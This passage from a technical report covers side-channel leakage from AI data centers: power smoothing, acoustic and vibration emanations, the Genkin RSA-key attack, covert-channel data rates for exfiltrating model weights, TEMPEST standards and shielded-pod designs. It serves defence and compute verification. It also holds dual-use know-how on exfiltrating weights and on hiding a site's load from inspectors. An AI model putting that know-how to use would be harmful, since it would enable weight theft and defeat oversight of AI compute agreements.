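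Storage of that size would hide the steps but not a restart. If 50,000 GPUs stop for ten minutes and their power falls by 40 MW, the batteries would have to absorb almost 7 megawatt-hours to keep the load constant, nearly 3,000 times as much as for a single step. Choukse and colleagues conclude that storage for such rare events doesn't necessarily pay. Filler computation could keep the load constant instead, but it would waste the same amount of energy. Useful work, such as answering customers' requests, would do so at little extra cost if the operator has enough of it ready.

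An operator could also hide its load from the utility and the neighbours by generating its own electricity, but secrecy alone would hardly justify building a power station. Gas turbines need permits, which Epoch already uses as evidence, and a gas supplier can measure the fuel. According to Nvidia, generating plants can take one to 90 minutes to adjust to a sudden rise in demand, so an isolated site would still need storage or smoothing.

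Smoothing makes a site harder to monitor from outside, including for inspectors checking whether its owner is keeping an agreement. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator may install smoothing equipment purely to protect the grid, so its presence is not a sign of cheating. Inspectors with access to the site could put their meter between the storage and the GPUs, where they could still measure the power swings.

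## What do sound and vibration reveal?

A microphone near a data center's machines reveals how hard they are working, much as a meter on the power line does. Researchers have also used sound recorded at close range to extract a complete cryptographic key from a laptop. No published experiment appears to have recovered a neural network's weights from sound.

### What vibrates, and how fast

A server's fans speed up when its chips draw more power, because there is more heat to remove. Each blade pushes a pulse of air as it passes, so the main tone depends on the speed of the fan:

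frequency in Hz = (revolutions per minute / 60) × number of blades

A seven-blade fan turning 4,000 times a minute hums at about 470 Hz. A cooling pump's impeller produces a tone in the same way, usually a lower one because pumps turn more slowly. In a quiet laboratory, Islam and colleagues found that the fan noise's energy grew with the 6.8th power of the servers' electricity use, so a 10% rise in electricity use nearly doubled the noise energy.

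The information in fan noise lies in changes of fan speed, which are slow because fans respond to temperature, and temperature takes time to rise. A 470 Hz tone therefore does not carry hundreds of bits per second. When Islam and colleagues raised the load on their test servers from 230 to 845 watts, the fans took about a minute to catch up. Training steps often last only a few seconds, so fan noise would blur many of them together.

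Coils and capacitors respond almost at once, because the current itself moves them. According to Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013), the useful part of the resulting coil whine is mostly above 10 kHz, and some of it is too high for people to hear. Above a few hundred kilohertz, the whine can't travel, because vibrating air heats up instead of carrying a wave. Even at 40 kHz, air absorbs roughly a decibel per metre, or about 100 dB over 100 m, in addition to the loss from spreading.

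These frequencies are far lower than a GPU's clock frequency. During one cycle of a 20 kHz tone, a 2 GHz chip goes through 100,000 clock cycles, and the sound reflects their combined effect. With 100 kHz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a maximum of 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take at least two and a half years to leak.

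### A key from a laptop's whine

Genkin and colleagues extracted 4,096-bit keys from laptops running GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The keys belonged to RSA, a cipher in which decryption means raising a very large number to a very large power. That takes many milliseconds, long enough to produce a recognizable sound. The attack recovers the key one bit at a time:

1. The attacker constructs an encrypted message whose decryption will sound different depending on whether the next bit of the key is 0 or 1.
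2. He emails it to the victim. Some mail programs decrypt incoming messages automatically.
3. He records the laptop. In one example, a strong tone at 35.2 kHz meant 0 and one at 38.1 kHz meant 1.
4. He uses the answer to construct the next message.

Extracting the whole key took less than an hour, or about one bit per second. A mobile phone worked from 30 cm away, and a microphone with a parabolic dish worked from 4 m. The team later extended the range to 10 m.

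The attack required the attacker to control what the laptop decrypted, and it relied on details of GnuPG that its developers changed when the researchers published. Programs that use blinding, which randomizes each message before decrypting it, appear less vulnerable. A server that decrypts stored weights would normally use AES, which processes a block far too quickly for a microphone to follow. RSA operations that unlock an AES key or prove a server's identity are slower and would be better targets.

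Genkin and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, that an attacker could rent space in a shared data center, install a server with a good microphone inside and extract keys from the machines around it. They also found the same slow fluctuations in the voltage of the laptop's case and at the far end of its Ethernet cable, so muffling the sound doesn't remove the leak.

### Coil whine from a GPU

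In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) applied the idea to neural networks. They recorded a gaming GPU and a Jetson Nano running well-known image classifiers, using a small microphone that covers 100 Hz to 80 kHz, placed in front of a 3D-printed reflector. They then trained a model to infer a network's architecture from the sound. They assume the attacker is a customer who has the device, can place a microphone close to the GPU and can choose the network's inputs. Like the radio experiment on the Jetson Nano, theirs tested only published designs.

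Recovering a model's weights, rather than just its architecture, is much harder by sound than by radio. The radio attacks isolated the moment when the chip handled a particular weight, but even at 80 kHz, one cycle of sound lasts about 25,000 cycles of a 2 GHz clock. Recording many runs reduces the noise but doesn't separate events that the microphone has merged. Genkin and colleagues solved this problem by choosing messages that made one bit of the key affect the sound for many milliseconds. An attacker would need inputs that do the same for a single weight, and the published work doesn't describe a way to find them.

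### The neighbours' fans

Islam and colleagues studied how a tenant in a shared data center could deliberately cause a power failure. The tenant has to raise his own load when his neighbours' load is high, so he listens to their fans to judge when that is.

The experiment took place in a university server room with 14 racks, with four microphones at the attacker's rack. One neighbour was a real rack of 20 servers, and two loudspeakers playing recorded server noise represented two others. The room's air conditioner drowned out the servers until the researchers filtered out everything below 200 Hz. Raising the real rack's power from 2.8 to 4 kW then increased the recorded noise energy by a factor of about 1.7. The relationship measured in the quiet laboratory would have predicted a factor of 11, which suggests that an ordinary server room hides much of the change in noise.

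A program then split the combined noise into groups of racks that grew louder and quieter together, so that the nearest rack wouldn't dominate the estimate. The attacker caught 54% of his opportunities, and 48% of his attacks succeeded, which is much better than guessing because opportunities existed only 6.7% of the time. But these percentages come from a simulated year, made by shuffling half-hour pieces of a 24-hour recording, and the room's other servers were idle nearly all the time. The researchers give the effective range as a few metres in one passage and more than 10 m in another, and they expect that an attacker in a large hall would need to rent several spaces.

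The task is easier for a whole room. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (Karimi et al., 2020) reports estimating a server room's power from its fan noise with more than 85% accuracy.

### In a GPU hall

An air-cooled GPU hall is often so loud that staff wear hearing protection. Most of this noise is below 10 kHz, so a filter can separate it from coil whine. Other servers' coil whine is a bigger problem for an attacker. Genkin and colleagues say that an attacker can tell several computers apart by their direction, or by differences in hardware and temperature, but a GPU hall can contain thousands of servers of the same model. If 1,000 of them were equally loud and equally far from the microphone, the target would be 30 dB quieter than the rest combined.

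A listener who only wants to know whether the hall is training a model doesn't need to separate the sounds of individual GPUs. GPUs that train together also pause together, so the whine of the whole hall should rise and fall with each training step. This follows from how the components work, but the sound would add little to what a fast power meter already shows.

Liquid cooling removes many of the fans, and with them most of the signal that Islam and colleagues used. They noted in 2018 that shared data centers mostly used air cooling, while liquid cooling was typical of high-performance computing. A modern GPU hall is more like a high-performance computing facility than a shared data center. The voltage regulators remain and still whine. Pumps remain too, but one pump often serves many racks, so its tone follows their total heat rather than the work of any one server.

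Some of the equipment, including chillers and transformers, stands outdoors. Chiller fans speed up as the heat from the whole site rises, over minutes or longer. Transformers hum at twice the mains frequency (120 Hz in the United States), and the part of the hum that comes from their windings gets louder as the current increases. A training run might therefore be audible outside the building as a hum that pulses with each training step, although how far it would carry is conjecture.

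### Through walls, pipes and fibre

Vibration travels much better along solid structures than through the air between them. When sound in thick steel reaches air, only about one part in 28,000 of its energy crosses the surface, a loss of 44 dB. When it reaches water, the loss is about 9 dB. A water-filled steel pipe bolted to a rack therefore carries vibration out of the hall well.

MIRI collected measurements of how much data such paths can carry. The measurements used purpose-built transmitters, not accidental leakage, and the solid paths had clean, flat surfaces and gel to improve contact. The last column shows how long it would take to send one terabyte of weights.

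| Path | Data rate | Time for one terabyte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m of air | 180 kilobits per second | 1.4 years |
| 0.7 m of air | 800 kilobits per second | Four months |
| Two steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them | 19 kilobits per second | 13 years |
| 50 mm of aluminium | 2 megabits per second | 46 days |
| 63.5 mm of steel | 17 megabits per second | Five days |

Only the data rates achieved through solid metal seriously threaten model weights. An attacker would have to attach one device to the inside of the metal and another to the outside, and get the weights to the inside device. MIRI expects inspections to reveal ultrasonic transmitters, which have no legitimate purpose in a server.

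An attacker could use optical fibre to pick up sound and vibration from a long distance. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends laser pulses along a fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light back. Vibration stretches the glass slightly, which changes the returning light, and the delay before that light returns gives the location of the vibration along the fibre. The attacker needs access to only one end of the fibre, and a data center has many fibres that lead off the site.

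According to MIRI, these systems work over kilometres, and a commercial instrument can follow vibrations up to 50 kHz. In the basic design, a longer fibre lowers the highest frequency the system can follow, because each pulse has to return before the next one leaves. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass, so a 1 km fibre allows 100,000 pulses per second, just enough to follow 50 kHz. A 10 km fibre can follow vibrations only up to 5 kHz, which would cover fans and pumps but miss most of the whine that revealed the RSA keys.

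A 2026 experiment used a sound source in air, 2 m from the fibre, and MIRI infers from it that the signal was about 25 dB stronger than the noise. With 50 kHz of bandwidth, the Shannon–Hartley formula then gives a limit of about 400,000 bits per second. MIRI says a source touching the fibre would avoid about 30 dB of loss, which would raise the limit to about 900,000 bits per second. It expects optimized hardware to reach megabits per second.

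Those limits apply to a deliberate transmitter. It is much less certain that a buried fibre could pick up useful detail from an unmodified server, because the server's capacitors vibrate faintly and a circuit board, a rack and a floor separate them from the fibre. Large pumps and chillers are more plausible targets, and their vibration would reveal the site's cooling load.

### Blocking the sound

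Shielding against radio waves doesn't necessarily stop sound. Genkin and colleagues recorded a computer's whine through a double metal honeycomb, a kind of vent that blocks radio waves but lets cooling air pass. Covering the honeycomb with cardboard eliminated the signal but would also have blocked the air.

A solid metal panel blocks much more airborne sound, mainly because it is heavy and the sound has to shake the whole sheet. Doubling the panel's weight or the sound's frequency adds about 6 dB of reduction. A 1 mm steel sheet reduces sound by about 11 dB at 100 Hz and 31 dB at 1,000 Hz. The rule fails near 12 kHz, where ripples in a sheet of that thickness travel at the speed of sound in air and more sound gets through. At high frequencies, openings matter more than thickness. If openings make up 1% of the panel, about 1% of the sound escapes through them, so the reduction can't be much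 more than 20 dB. A lined duct with bends lets air out while absorbing much of the whine.

The panel should not touch the racks, or vibration will pass straight into it. With an air gap between them, the vibration has to cross from metal to air and back, which weakens it. The gap helps less at low frequencies, because thin sheets move as a whole and the trapped air acts as a spring between them.

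Springs or rubber mounts protect the floor. A machine on springs has a natural frequency f₀ at which it bounces. If damping is small, the fraction of a vibration at a higher frequency f that reaches the floor is

1 / ((f/f₀)² − 1)

If the springs compress by 1 cm under the machine's weight, f₀ is 5 Hz. A pump that shakes at 25 Hz then passes on one twenty-fourth of its vibration, a reduction of about 28 dB. Close to 5 Hz, the springs amplify the vibration. A rigid pipe would carry vibration past the springs, so the pump also needs flexible hoses, though some sound will still travel through the water. Many buildings already have such mounts under pumps and chillers to reduce noise.

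An operator can also make the sound less informative. Fans that run at a constant speed reveal nothing about the load, but they must run fast enough for the heaviest load, and doubling a fan's speed takes about eight times as much power. Loud noise over a wide band would mask the whine, and the discomfort that Genkin and colleagues mention matters less in a hall where people rarely work. To protect encryption keys, they favour changing the software so that its sound no longer depends on the key. This often adds little overhead, and most encryption software already includes some such protection.

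### Rules written for speech

US rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms that hold classified intelligence, base their acoustic standards on what a person outside could hear. The technical specifications for Intelligence Community Directive 705 define these standards as sound groups. Sound Group 3 requires walls with a sound transmission class of 45, at which someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Sound Group 4, for rooms with amplified sound such as video-conference rooms, requires a class of 50.

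The sound transmission class is roughly the number of decibels a wall removes between 125 and 4,000 Hz, the range that matters most for speech. A wall can therefore meet the specifications without being tested at 35 kHz, the frequency at which a laptop leaked its key. The specifications are meant only to prevent accidental overhearing, and they exclude deliberate interception with technical equipment. Genkin and colleagues point out that declassified TEMPEST documents describe sound from mechanical and electromechanical devices but don't mention modern electronic computers, though classified rules may cover them.

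AI developers have more reason to worry about eavesdropping on conversations in control rooms and offices than about GPU noise. The Great Seal bug collected speech for years, and an engineer explaining a model's design in a meeting gives a listener more than any acoustic experiment has obtained from a GPU. The sound of typing can also expose passwords, because keyboard keys differ in sound and timing, but it does not expose RSA keys, which people don't type.

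*Lend Me Your Ear*, by Genkin, Nissan and colleagues, reports that microphones built into ordinary PCs also pick up electromagnetic leakage from the computer's own calculations. Some of this leakage survives in the compressed sound of an internet call, so someone on the other end could analyze it without coming near the building. GPU servers don't normally have microphones, but the laptops and phones of the people who run them do. Keeping those devices out of rooms where staff discuss designs or handle keys protects against eavesdropping on both speech and computation.

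## How do TEMPEST standards and zones work?

TEMPEST standards limit the emissions from which an eavesdropper could recover secrets. Ordinary interference rules protect radio reception, so they limit how strongly a device may emit at each frequency, whatever the emission contains. A device can therefore meet those rules and still leak secrets. For example, Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues describe a faint signal that barely shows in a broad scan but clearly follows a typist's keystrokes once the tester narrows the receiver's bandwidth and lines up the recording with the typing.

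A TEMPEST tester looks for emissions correlated with the secret data. An electrically noisy fan motor can pass because its noise is unrelated to the data, while a much weaker signal from a keyboard cable can fail. Emissions from encrypted data don't count either. *Compromised emissions*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the critical part of the radiation as the part that contains unencrypted information.

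According to *TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024), French, NATO and European standards all cover equipment tests, site zoning and installation rules. US standards cover the same three subjects.

### Testing equipment

The US test standard is the NSA's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1992). The published parts describe this procedure:

1. The laboratory writes a test plan and identifies the signals inside the equipment that carry unencrypted secrets.
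2. It measures the background noise in a test chamber, then runs known test patterns through the equipment there.
3. It searches a range of frequencies, in the air and on cables, for emissions that correlate with one of the secret signals.
4. It takes at least three measurements for every tenfold range of frequency and plots them against the limits.
5. If a correlated emission exceeds the limit, the laboratory works out whether an eavesdropper could recover the data from it. Some emissions follow the data without revealing it.
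6. It sends a report to the sponsoring organization, with recordings of the emissions and any installation details that the equipment needs in order to pass.

In a simpler procedure, the laboratory records the strongest emissions of any kind. If they are all below the limit, it doesn't have to find out what caused them.

The sponsor must also approve the laboratory's test facility and instruments, normally for three years at a time. The laboratory must check the instruments' calibration every six months.

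The US standard has three levels of strictness, and NATO's equivalent, SDIP-27, has three matching ones. The trade website Test & Measurement Tips gives the distance at which each level assumes an attacker could listen:

| NATO level | US level | Assumed position of the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | I | 1 m away, or in a neighbouring room |
| B | II | 20 m away with nothing in between, or the equivalent through walls |
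| C | III | 100 m away with nothing in between, or the equivalent through walls |

The limits are classified, but the distances suggest how much the limits differ. If the limits followed only the 20 dB rule for distance, then compared with a Level A device, a Level B device could emit 26 dB more and a Level C device 40 dB more, which is 10,000 times the power. The real differences may not match these figures, partly because lower frequencies are still in the near field at 1 m.

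### Zoning a site

Zoning matches equipment to its location, because a device whose emissions are readable at 20 m may be safe in the middle of a large site but not beside a street. The owner works out how much a signal weakens between a room and the nearest place where an eavesdropper could listen, then chooses equipment whose emissions are weak enough for that room. NATO's zoning procedures are in SDIP-28, which is not public, but Germany publishes the outline of its own system.

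BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* describes a room's position by its equivalent distance, which is how far a signal would have to travel through open space to weaken by the same amount. BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* gives the minimum class of device for each zone:

| Zone | Equivalent distance | Minimum for SECRET data | Minimum for CONFIDENTIAL data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
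| 0 | 8 to 20 m | Level A device | Zone 1 device |
| 1 | 20 to 100 m | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 m | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| 3 | Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

Level A devices must emit very little signal, both through the air and along their cables, which makes them noticeably more expensive. Many ordinary commercial devices already meet the limits for Zone 3, but each unit still has to pass an emission test before it handles classified data.

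Since 20 dB of attenuation is worth a tenfold increase in distance, the equivalent distance is

d × 10^(A/20)

where d is the real distance in metres and A is the attenuation of the walls in decibels.

Suppose a room is 30 m from the nearest ground that the owner doesn't control. BSI says that masonry, concrete and glass are no significant obstacle to radio waves, and Kuhn would count on no more than 5 dB from a wall. With 5 dB, the equivalent distance is 30 × 10^0.25, or about 53 m. That puts the room in Zone 1, so a computer handling SECRET data there has to be at least a Zone 1 device. The table shows how the answer changes with the site and the shielding, using assumed attenuations:

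| Room | Real distance | Attenuation | Equivalent distance | Zone | Device for SECRET data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office beside a street | 12 m | None | 12 m | 0 | Level A |
| Room behind an ordinary wall | 30 m | 5 dB | 53 m | 1 | Zone 1 |
| The same room lined with steel mesh | 30 m | 20 dB | 300 m | 2 | Zone 2 |
| The same room inside a metal enclosure | 30 m | 40 dB | 3,000 m | 3 | Zone 3 |
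| Unshielded room on a very large site | 1,200 m | None | 1,200 m | 3 | Zone 3 |

An owner can therefore get the same protection from metal shielding or from more distance to the boundary. The room 30 m from the boundary needs just over 30 dB of attenuation to reach Zone 3, where much ordinary equipment is acceptable.

US assessors measure a building's attenuation, or how much it weakens signals, using a procedure in NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a manual from the interagency committee that then set security rules for classified US systems. They test four bands between 10 and 1,000 MHz and compare the results with measurements between two antennas 20 m apart in an open field. By the 20 dB rule, a signal that arrives 14 dB weaker than in the field has lost as much strength as it would over 100 m in the open.

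The radio experiments on gaming GPUs detected signals at about 1,700 and 2,565 MHz, above that range. A building that blocks 1,000 MHz signals well may block these higher frequencies less effectively, because shorter waves pass more easily through small gaps. Later editions of the procedure may cover higher frequencies.

Measurements through the air can also miss emissions that leave along power cables, air-conditioning ducts and metal pipes. BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* therefore requires the owner to have sole control of this infrastructure throughout the protected area. A tenant in a shared building doesn't have that control. If a site fails this requirement, BSI requires Level A devices or a shielded enclosure with a filter on every outgoing line. BSI also decides case by case on any room where the owner controls less than 8 m in every direction.

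### Keeping RED and BLACK apart

Inside a site, installation rules keep RED equipment and cables, which carry unencrypted secrets, apart from BLACK ones, which carry only encrypted or non-secret data. A BLACK cable that runs too close to a RED machine can pick up secrets and carry them off the site, as the telex line at the French embassy in London did.

NSTISSC's recommended separations were fairly short:

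- A RED processor should be at least 50 cm from any BLACK cable that leaves the site if it meets Level I, and 1 m otherwise.
- RED cables should be at least 5 cm from such BLACK cables, or 15 cm if they run side by side for more than 30 m.
- A RED processor that doesn't meet Level I should be at least 3 m from a radio transmitter.
- RED and BLACK optical fibres may share a duct, but not a multi-fibre cable.

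How strict the rules are also depends on the inspectable space, the area around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical or where someone has the legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropping device. If the space extends more than 100 m, a RED processor doesn't need to be separated from ordinary BLACK equipment, only from lines that leave the space or connect to a transmitter. If the space extends less than 20 m, NSTISSC warns that equipment below Level I may be hazardous even with the recommended separations.

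Pipes and ducts also need treatment, usually a non-conductive section inserted where they cross the boundary of the inspectable space. NSTISSC recommends this only where practical, because fire and building codes take priority.

For power lines, NSTISSC prefers a filter on each piece of equipment to one large filter for the whole site. The large filter costs more and generally works less well. A filter for one machine carries less current, and the engineer can match it to a known load. NSTISSC doesn't require power filters if the site's transformer is within the inspectable space and supplies an average of at least 100 kVA (roughly 100 kilowatts). A 100 MW data center draws about a thousand times that much. NSTISSC gives no reason for this exemption, but a transformer tends to weaken high-frequency signals, and machines that share a supply partly mask one another.

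### Rooms, cables and enclosures

Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rule for SCIFs, mostly aims to prevent break-ins and overheard conversations. Under its technical specifications, a government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) decides whether a site needs countermeasures against emanations. The builder adds radio-blocking foil to the walls if the CTTA calls for it, so a room can meet the directive without being shielded against radio waves.

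CNSSI 7003 covers cables that carry unencrypted secrets through less secure areas. The owner can run such a cable through hardened conduit, fit an alarm or keep it under observation, so that nobody can reach it unnoticed. These measures mainly protect against tapping. Optical fibre doesn't have copper's emanation problem, but NSTISSC notes that it is still vulnerable to tampering. If a fibre cable has a steel strand for strength, the strand can also conduct stray signals, so a RED cable with one needs the same treatment as a metal cable.

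NSA 94-106, a 1994 specification for shielded enclosures, sets how much an enclosure must weaken signals, whatever equipment is inside. The enclosure must weaken radio waves up to 10 GHz by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion in power. The requirement is much lower for slowly changing magnetic fields, about 20 dB at 1 kHz, because ordinary sheet metal does little to stop them.

In the zoning formula, 100 dB of shielding has the same effect as increasing the distance from 30 m to 3,000 km. With that much shielding, the distance to the fence hardly matters, and the main risks are a worn door seal, a damaged seam or an unfiltered cable.

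The Council of the EU (2019) similarly bases its protection on either zoning combined with tested equipment or a shielded enclosure for the systems.

### Which editions apply, and what is public

Outsiders cannot easily tell which edition of a TEMPEST standard is in force. The NSA's web page *TEMPEST Certification Program*, last reviewed in April 2012, describes TEMPEST/1-92 as the national standard. DTB, an NSA-certified laboratory, offers tests to that standard and to a later memorandum, CNSSAM TEMPEST 01-02, according to its web page *TEMPEST Services*. Neither page shows that a newer edition has replaced TEMPEST/1-92.

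Ignyte's copy of *V-245755*, an entry in a US defence security checklist, cites CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13, dated 17 January 2014, as the RED/BLACK guidance for installation. NATO's *AC322 D(2019)0041 REV1* cites SDIP-27/2 of May 2016 for NATO equipment tests.

| Subject | US document | NATO document | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment tests | TEMPEST/1-92 | SDIP-27/2 | About half of the US text, without the limits |
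| Zoning | TEMPEST/2-92, as cited in 1995 | SDIP-28 | Outlines only |
| Installation | CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13 | SDIP-29 | The superseded US guidance of 1995 |
| Secure rooms | ICD 705 and its specifications | | The full text |
| Protected cabling | CNSSI 7003 (2015) | | The full text |
| Shielded enclosures | NSA 94-106 | | The specification is unclassified |

Much of what is public about TEMPEST standards came out through a freedom-of-information request made in 1998. The request covered 22 TEMPEST documents, and the NSA at first released parts of only two. It blacked out about half of the 172 pages of TEMPEST/1-92, including some section headings. After an appeal, the agency released more documents, including the 1995 installation guidance. That guidance lists the classifications of related standards, which show that even the glossary of TEMPEST terms was secret.

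Engineers can find out how far apart to run two cables and how well a metal room should block a signal, but the limits on how much a server may emit are secret, so they can't tell from their own measurements whether it would pass. The US Department of Defense's unclassified handbook *MIL-HDBK-232A* explains the basics of RED/BLACK engineering.

### Who can get a certificate

A private company without classified contracts probably can't get official US approval for a site. Under NSTISSC's rules, a CTTA must be a US government employee appointed by a department or agency, and the guidance is meant for government bodies and their contractors. A room for classified intelligence also needs a government sponsor. A developer that does classified work could seek approval for the rooms where it does that work, but that approval would not automatically cover the rest of its data centers.

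To certify a product, the NSA first evaluates the manufacturer's production process, then approves a proposal and a test plan. The manufacturer has a production unit tested and submits the results, a list of the product's security-critical features and a record of its exact configuration. The NSA publishes its list of certified products for government bodies and their contractors. Its list of certified test laboratories is also open to eligible manufacturers of TEMPEST products. An AI developer that only wants to protect its own servers doesn't belong to any of these groups.

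Germany's conditions are more explicit. A manufacturer applying to BSI has to show that a federal authority needs the product, for example by submitting the authority's tender documents. The manufacturer also needs security clearance to see some details of the tests, which are classified. But BSI allows people outside government to buy and use hardware that has passed. A German company with no classified work could therefore buy a tested computer, but it would need a government customer to get its own server design approved.

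NATO publishes a list of certified TEMPEST vendors but warns that its product information may be incomplete. The list includes commercial companies such as Airbus Defence and Space, so a developer could at least approach experienced suppliers.

A company can also use parts of the system without getting a certificate. It can build a shielded room to NSA 94-106, hire a commercial firm to measure the attenuation and follow the published separation rules. Customers would have to rely on the company's own claims about the equipment inside. *S 4.89 Emission security*, German guidance for organisations in general, recommends that those with high confidentiality needs check whether low-emission devices would be useful. It says a Zone 1 device is adequate in many cases.

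### New Zealand's public manual

New Zealand publishes its policy but not the technical details. *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025) is a section of the government's information security manual, written by GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency. It refers to separate documents on installation, threats and countermeasures, and laboratory tests, all classified CONFIDENTIAL.

New Zealand's policy depends heavily on location. A government agency that takes a system for classified data overseas must ask GCSB for help with a threat assessment and follow any installation rules that result. Within New Zealand, an agency must consult GCSB if there are radio transmitters in or near the facility. Transmitters matter because their signals carry data out of nearby equipment, which is called the "Nonstop" effect.

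GCSB says that not all equipment in a secure facility within New Zealand needs a TEMPEST test. It must still meet the ordinary standards for electromagnetic interference, which limit emissions whether or not they contain secrets. For untested equipment, New Zealand relies on the low threat at home and on good installation. GCSB also advises agencies to do the assessment early and install good cabling from the start, because cabling is very expensive to replace later if the threat increases.

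In Germany, by contrast, the BSI requires every device to pass an emission test before it handles classified data, even in Zone 3. The two countries therefore disagree about whether a protected location makes individual tests unnecessary.

### What the standards assume about equipment

TEMPEST testing developed around separate machines, such as a cipher machine, a printer or an office computer. BSI normally approves a computer as a set, which consists of a base unit, a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, along with the cables between them. Approval belongs to that exact set:

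- Adding a network card or a second monitor cancels the approval.
- Replacing a part with a better model creates a new product, which needs a new approval.
- Combining parts from two approved sets also creates a new product.
- Removing a part is allowed, but somebody has to seal the opening and test the machine again.

Each computer also needs its own short measurement before it handles classified data, to catch defects that were not in the model BSI approved. A loose seal is enough for BSI to forbid delivery.

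These rules are strict because, as NSTISSC warns, a system can emit readable signals beyond its boundary even if every component meets the standard. Emissions also depend on the length and shielding of the connecting cables and on how each unit is grounded, so combining two certified machines doesn't produce a certified system.

To follow the test procedure, the laboratory must also be able to list the signals that carry secrets and make the machine repeat known patterns. This is fairly simple for a keyboard, because each key produces a particular code. It gets harder as a machine handles more data in parallel, and the appendices of TEMPEST/1-92 include separate guidelines for equipment that processes data in parallel.

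All this makes certification practical for a machine that a government buys in a standard form and leaves unchanged for years. Some systems are so large and complex that protecting the individual equipment would be impossible or exorbitantly expensive. For these, NSTISSC allows the owner to shield the whole facility and treat every power line, signal cable and pipe that passes through the shield, but only after thoroughly comparing the cost with the alternatives.

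## Should the server, the rack or the building be protected?

A developer can protect the server, the rack, the pod or the hall, rely on the distance to the fence, or combine these. For a large GPU cluster, a barrier around the hall or a group of racks is more practical than certified servers, because the operator can replace equipment inside it without retesting everything. However, a barrier around the hall does not protect against people and devices inside it.

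### What the barrier has to fit

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs, cooled by liquid that is piped in and out. If each GPU draws 1 kW and the GPUs account for 60% of the power, the rack draws 120 kW. According to MIRI, a pod of eight such racks has 64 power cables and, for training, hundreds of optical links to the rest of the cluster. A site with 50,000 GPUs would have about 700 racks, or 87 pods.

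The barrier also has to allow for repairs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Whole racks also go out of date quickly. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the GB300 rack's successor, Rubin, has 2.5 times its computing power for inference and twice its internal bandwidth.

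### Certified servers

A certified server weakens the signal at its source, so it gives some protection even against a listener in the next aisle. But certification applies only to a fixed configuration, and Germany's BSI also requires a short measurement of every machine.

If each server holds four GPUs, the 50,000-GPU site has 12,500 servers. If the short measurement takes an hour, one crew working eight hours a day would need more than six years to test them all. A developer could hire more crews, but if the site repairs one server an hour around the clock, retesting repaired servers would occupy three crews full time.

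Extra staff would not solve the problem that each new generation of racks needs its own approval. If approval took a year, the developer might install certified GB300 racks just as competitors were installing Rubin racks with 2.5 times the computing power. The old test results would be little help with the new rack, because doubling the internal bandwidth requires faster links or more of them, and either changes the emissions.

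Copper cables also connect the GPUs in each server to GPUs in other servers in these racks, and those cables can radiate however well the manufacturer shields each server. Certifying the rack as one unit would make more sense, but then replacing any of its servers with a different version would change the certified product.

Encryption could reduce how much equipment needs protection. If the GPUs encrypt everything they send one another, the cables no longer carry readable secrets, but the GPUs still need protection.

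### Shielded racks

A shielded rack is a metal cabinet with a sealed door and a filter on each power cable. To test it, an engineer puts a transmitter inside and measures how much of the signal gets out. The test doesn't require knowing which signals in the servers carry secrets, and a commercial firm can do it. The operator can then replace the servers without another test, as long as the cabinet stays the same. New servers that need thicker power cables or wider pipes would require new openings and another test.

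MIRI cites tests in which existing enclosures achieved the 100 dB of shielding required by the NSA's 94-106 specification, but warns that the need for airflow, heavy power cables and optical links would make this difficult around AI racks.

Liquid cooling makes a rack easier to shield because the rack needs smaller openings. To remove 120 kW with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to move about 6.6 cubic metres of air per second, which takes openings of more than a square metre. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same heat at about 3 litres per second, through a pipe roughly 5 cm wide. But some liquid-cooled racks still use air to remove part of their heat. If air removes 15% of the 120 kW, the rack needs a cubic metre of air per second.

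Repairs are harder to deal with. If every closed rack weakens its signals by 100 dB and an open one doesn't weaken them at all, one open rack leaks about 14 million times as much as the other 700 together. The operator can stop secret work on a rack before opening it, but up to 72 GPUs then sit idle while a technician replaces one server. At one repair an hour across all the racks, technicians would open each rack about once a month, and somebody should check the door seal every time.

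The cabinet protects against a listener in the aisle or a device in a neighbouring rack, but not against a technician who opens the door or an implant that was already in the server when it arrived.

### Shielded pods

MIRI proposes an enclosure around a pod of eight NVL72 racks:

- Sheet metal covers at least five sides, with doors for maintenance.
- Cables, pipes and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends.
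- More sheet metal separates the racks, so that they can't easily signal to one another.
- The racks don't touch the enclosure, and the builder grounds the coolant pipes to its walls.
- Inside the enclosure, the cooling water falls through air into a plastic tank. The gap stops ultrasound from travelling along the water.

The design also includes a radio transmitter inside the enclosure that masks the racks' signals with noise. MIRI calculates that a signal has to be 62 dB weaker than the noise to limit a channel 1 GHz wide to one kilobit per second. In its formula, the metal weakens only the signal, but with the transmitter inside the enclosure, the metal weakens the noise too. Suppose the noise is 30 dB stronger than the signal and the enclosure weakens both by 40 dB. Outside, the signal is still only 30 dB below the transmitter's noise, whereas the formula would give 70 dB. The metal helps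 further only if it weakens the signal to well below the background noise that was already there.

The design provides less shielding than the NSA's specification requires, because the inspectors it is meant for can tolerate a small leak. MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1% of the price of the racks. The design is the result of three weeks of research, and MIRI advises anyone considering it to first build a prototype and try to defeat it.

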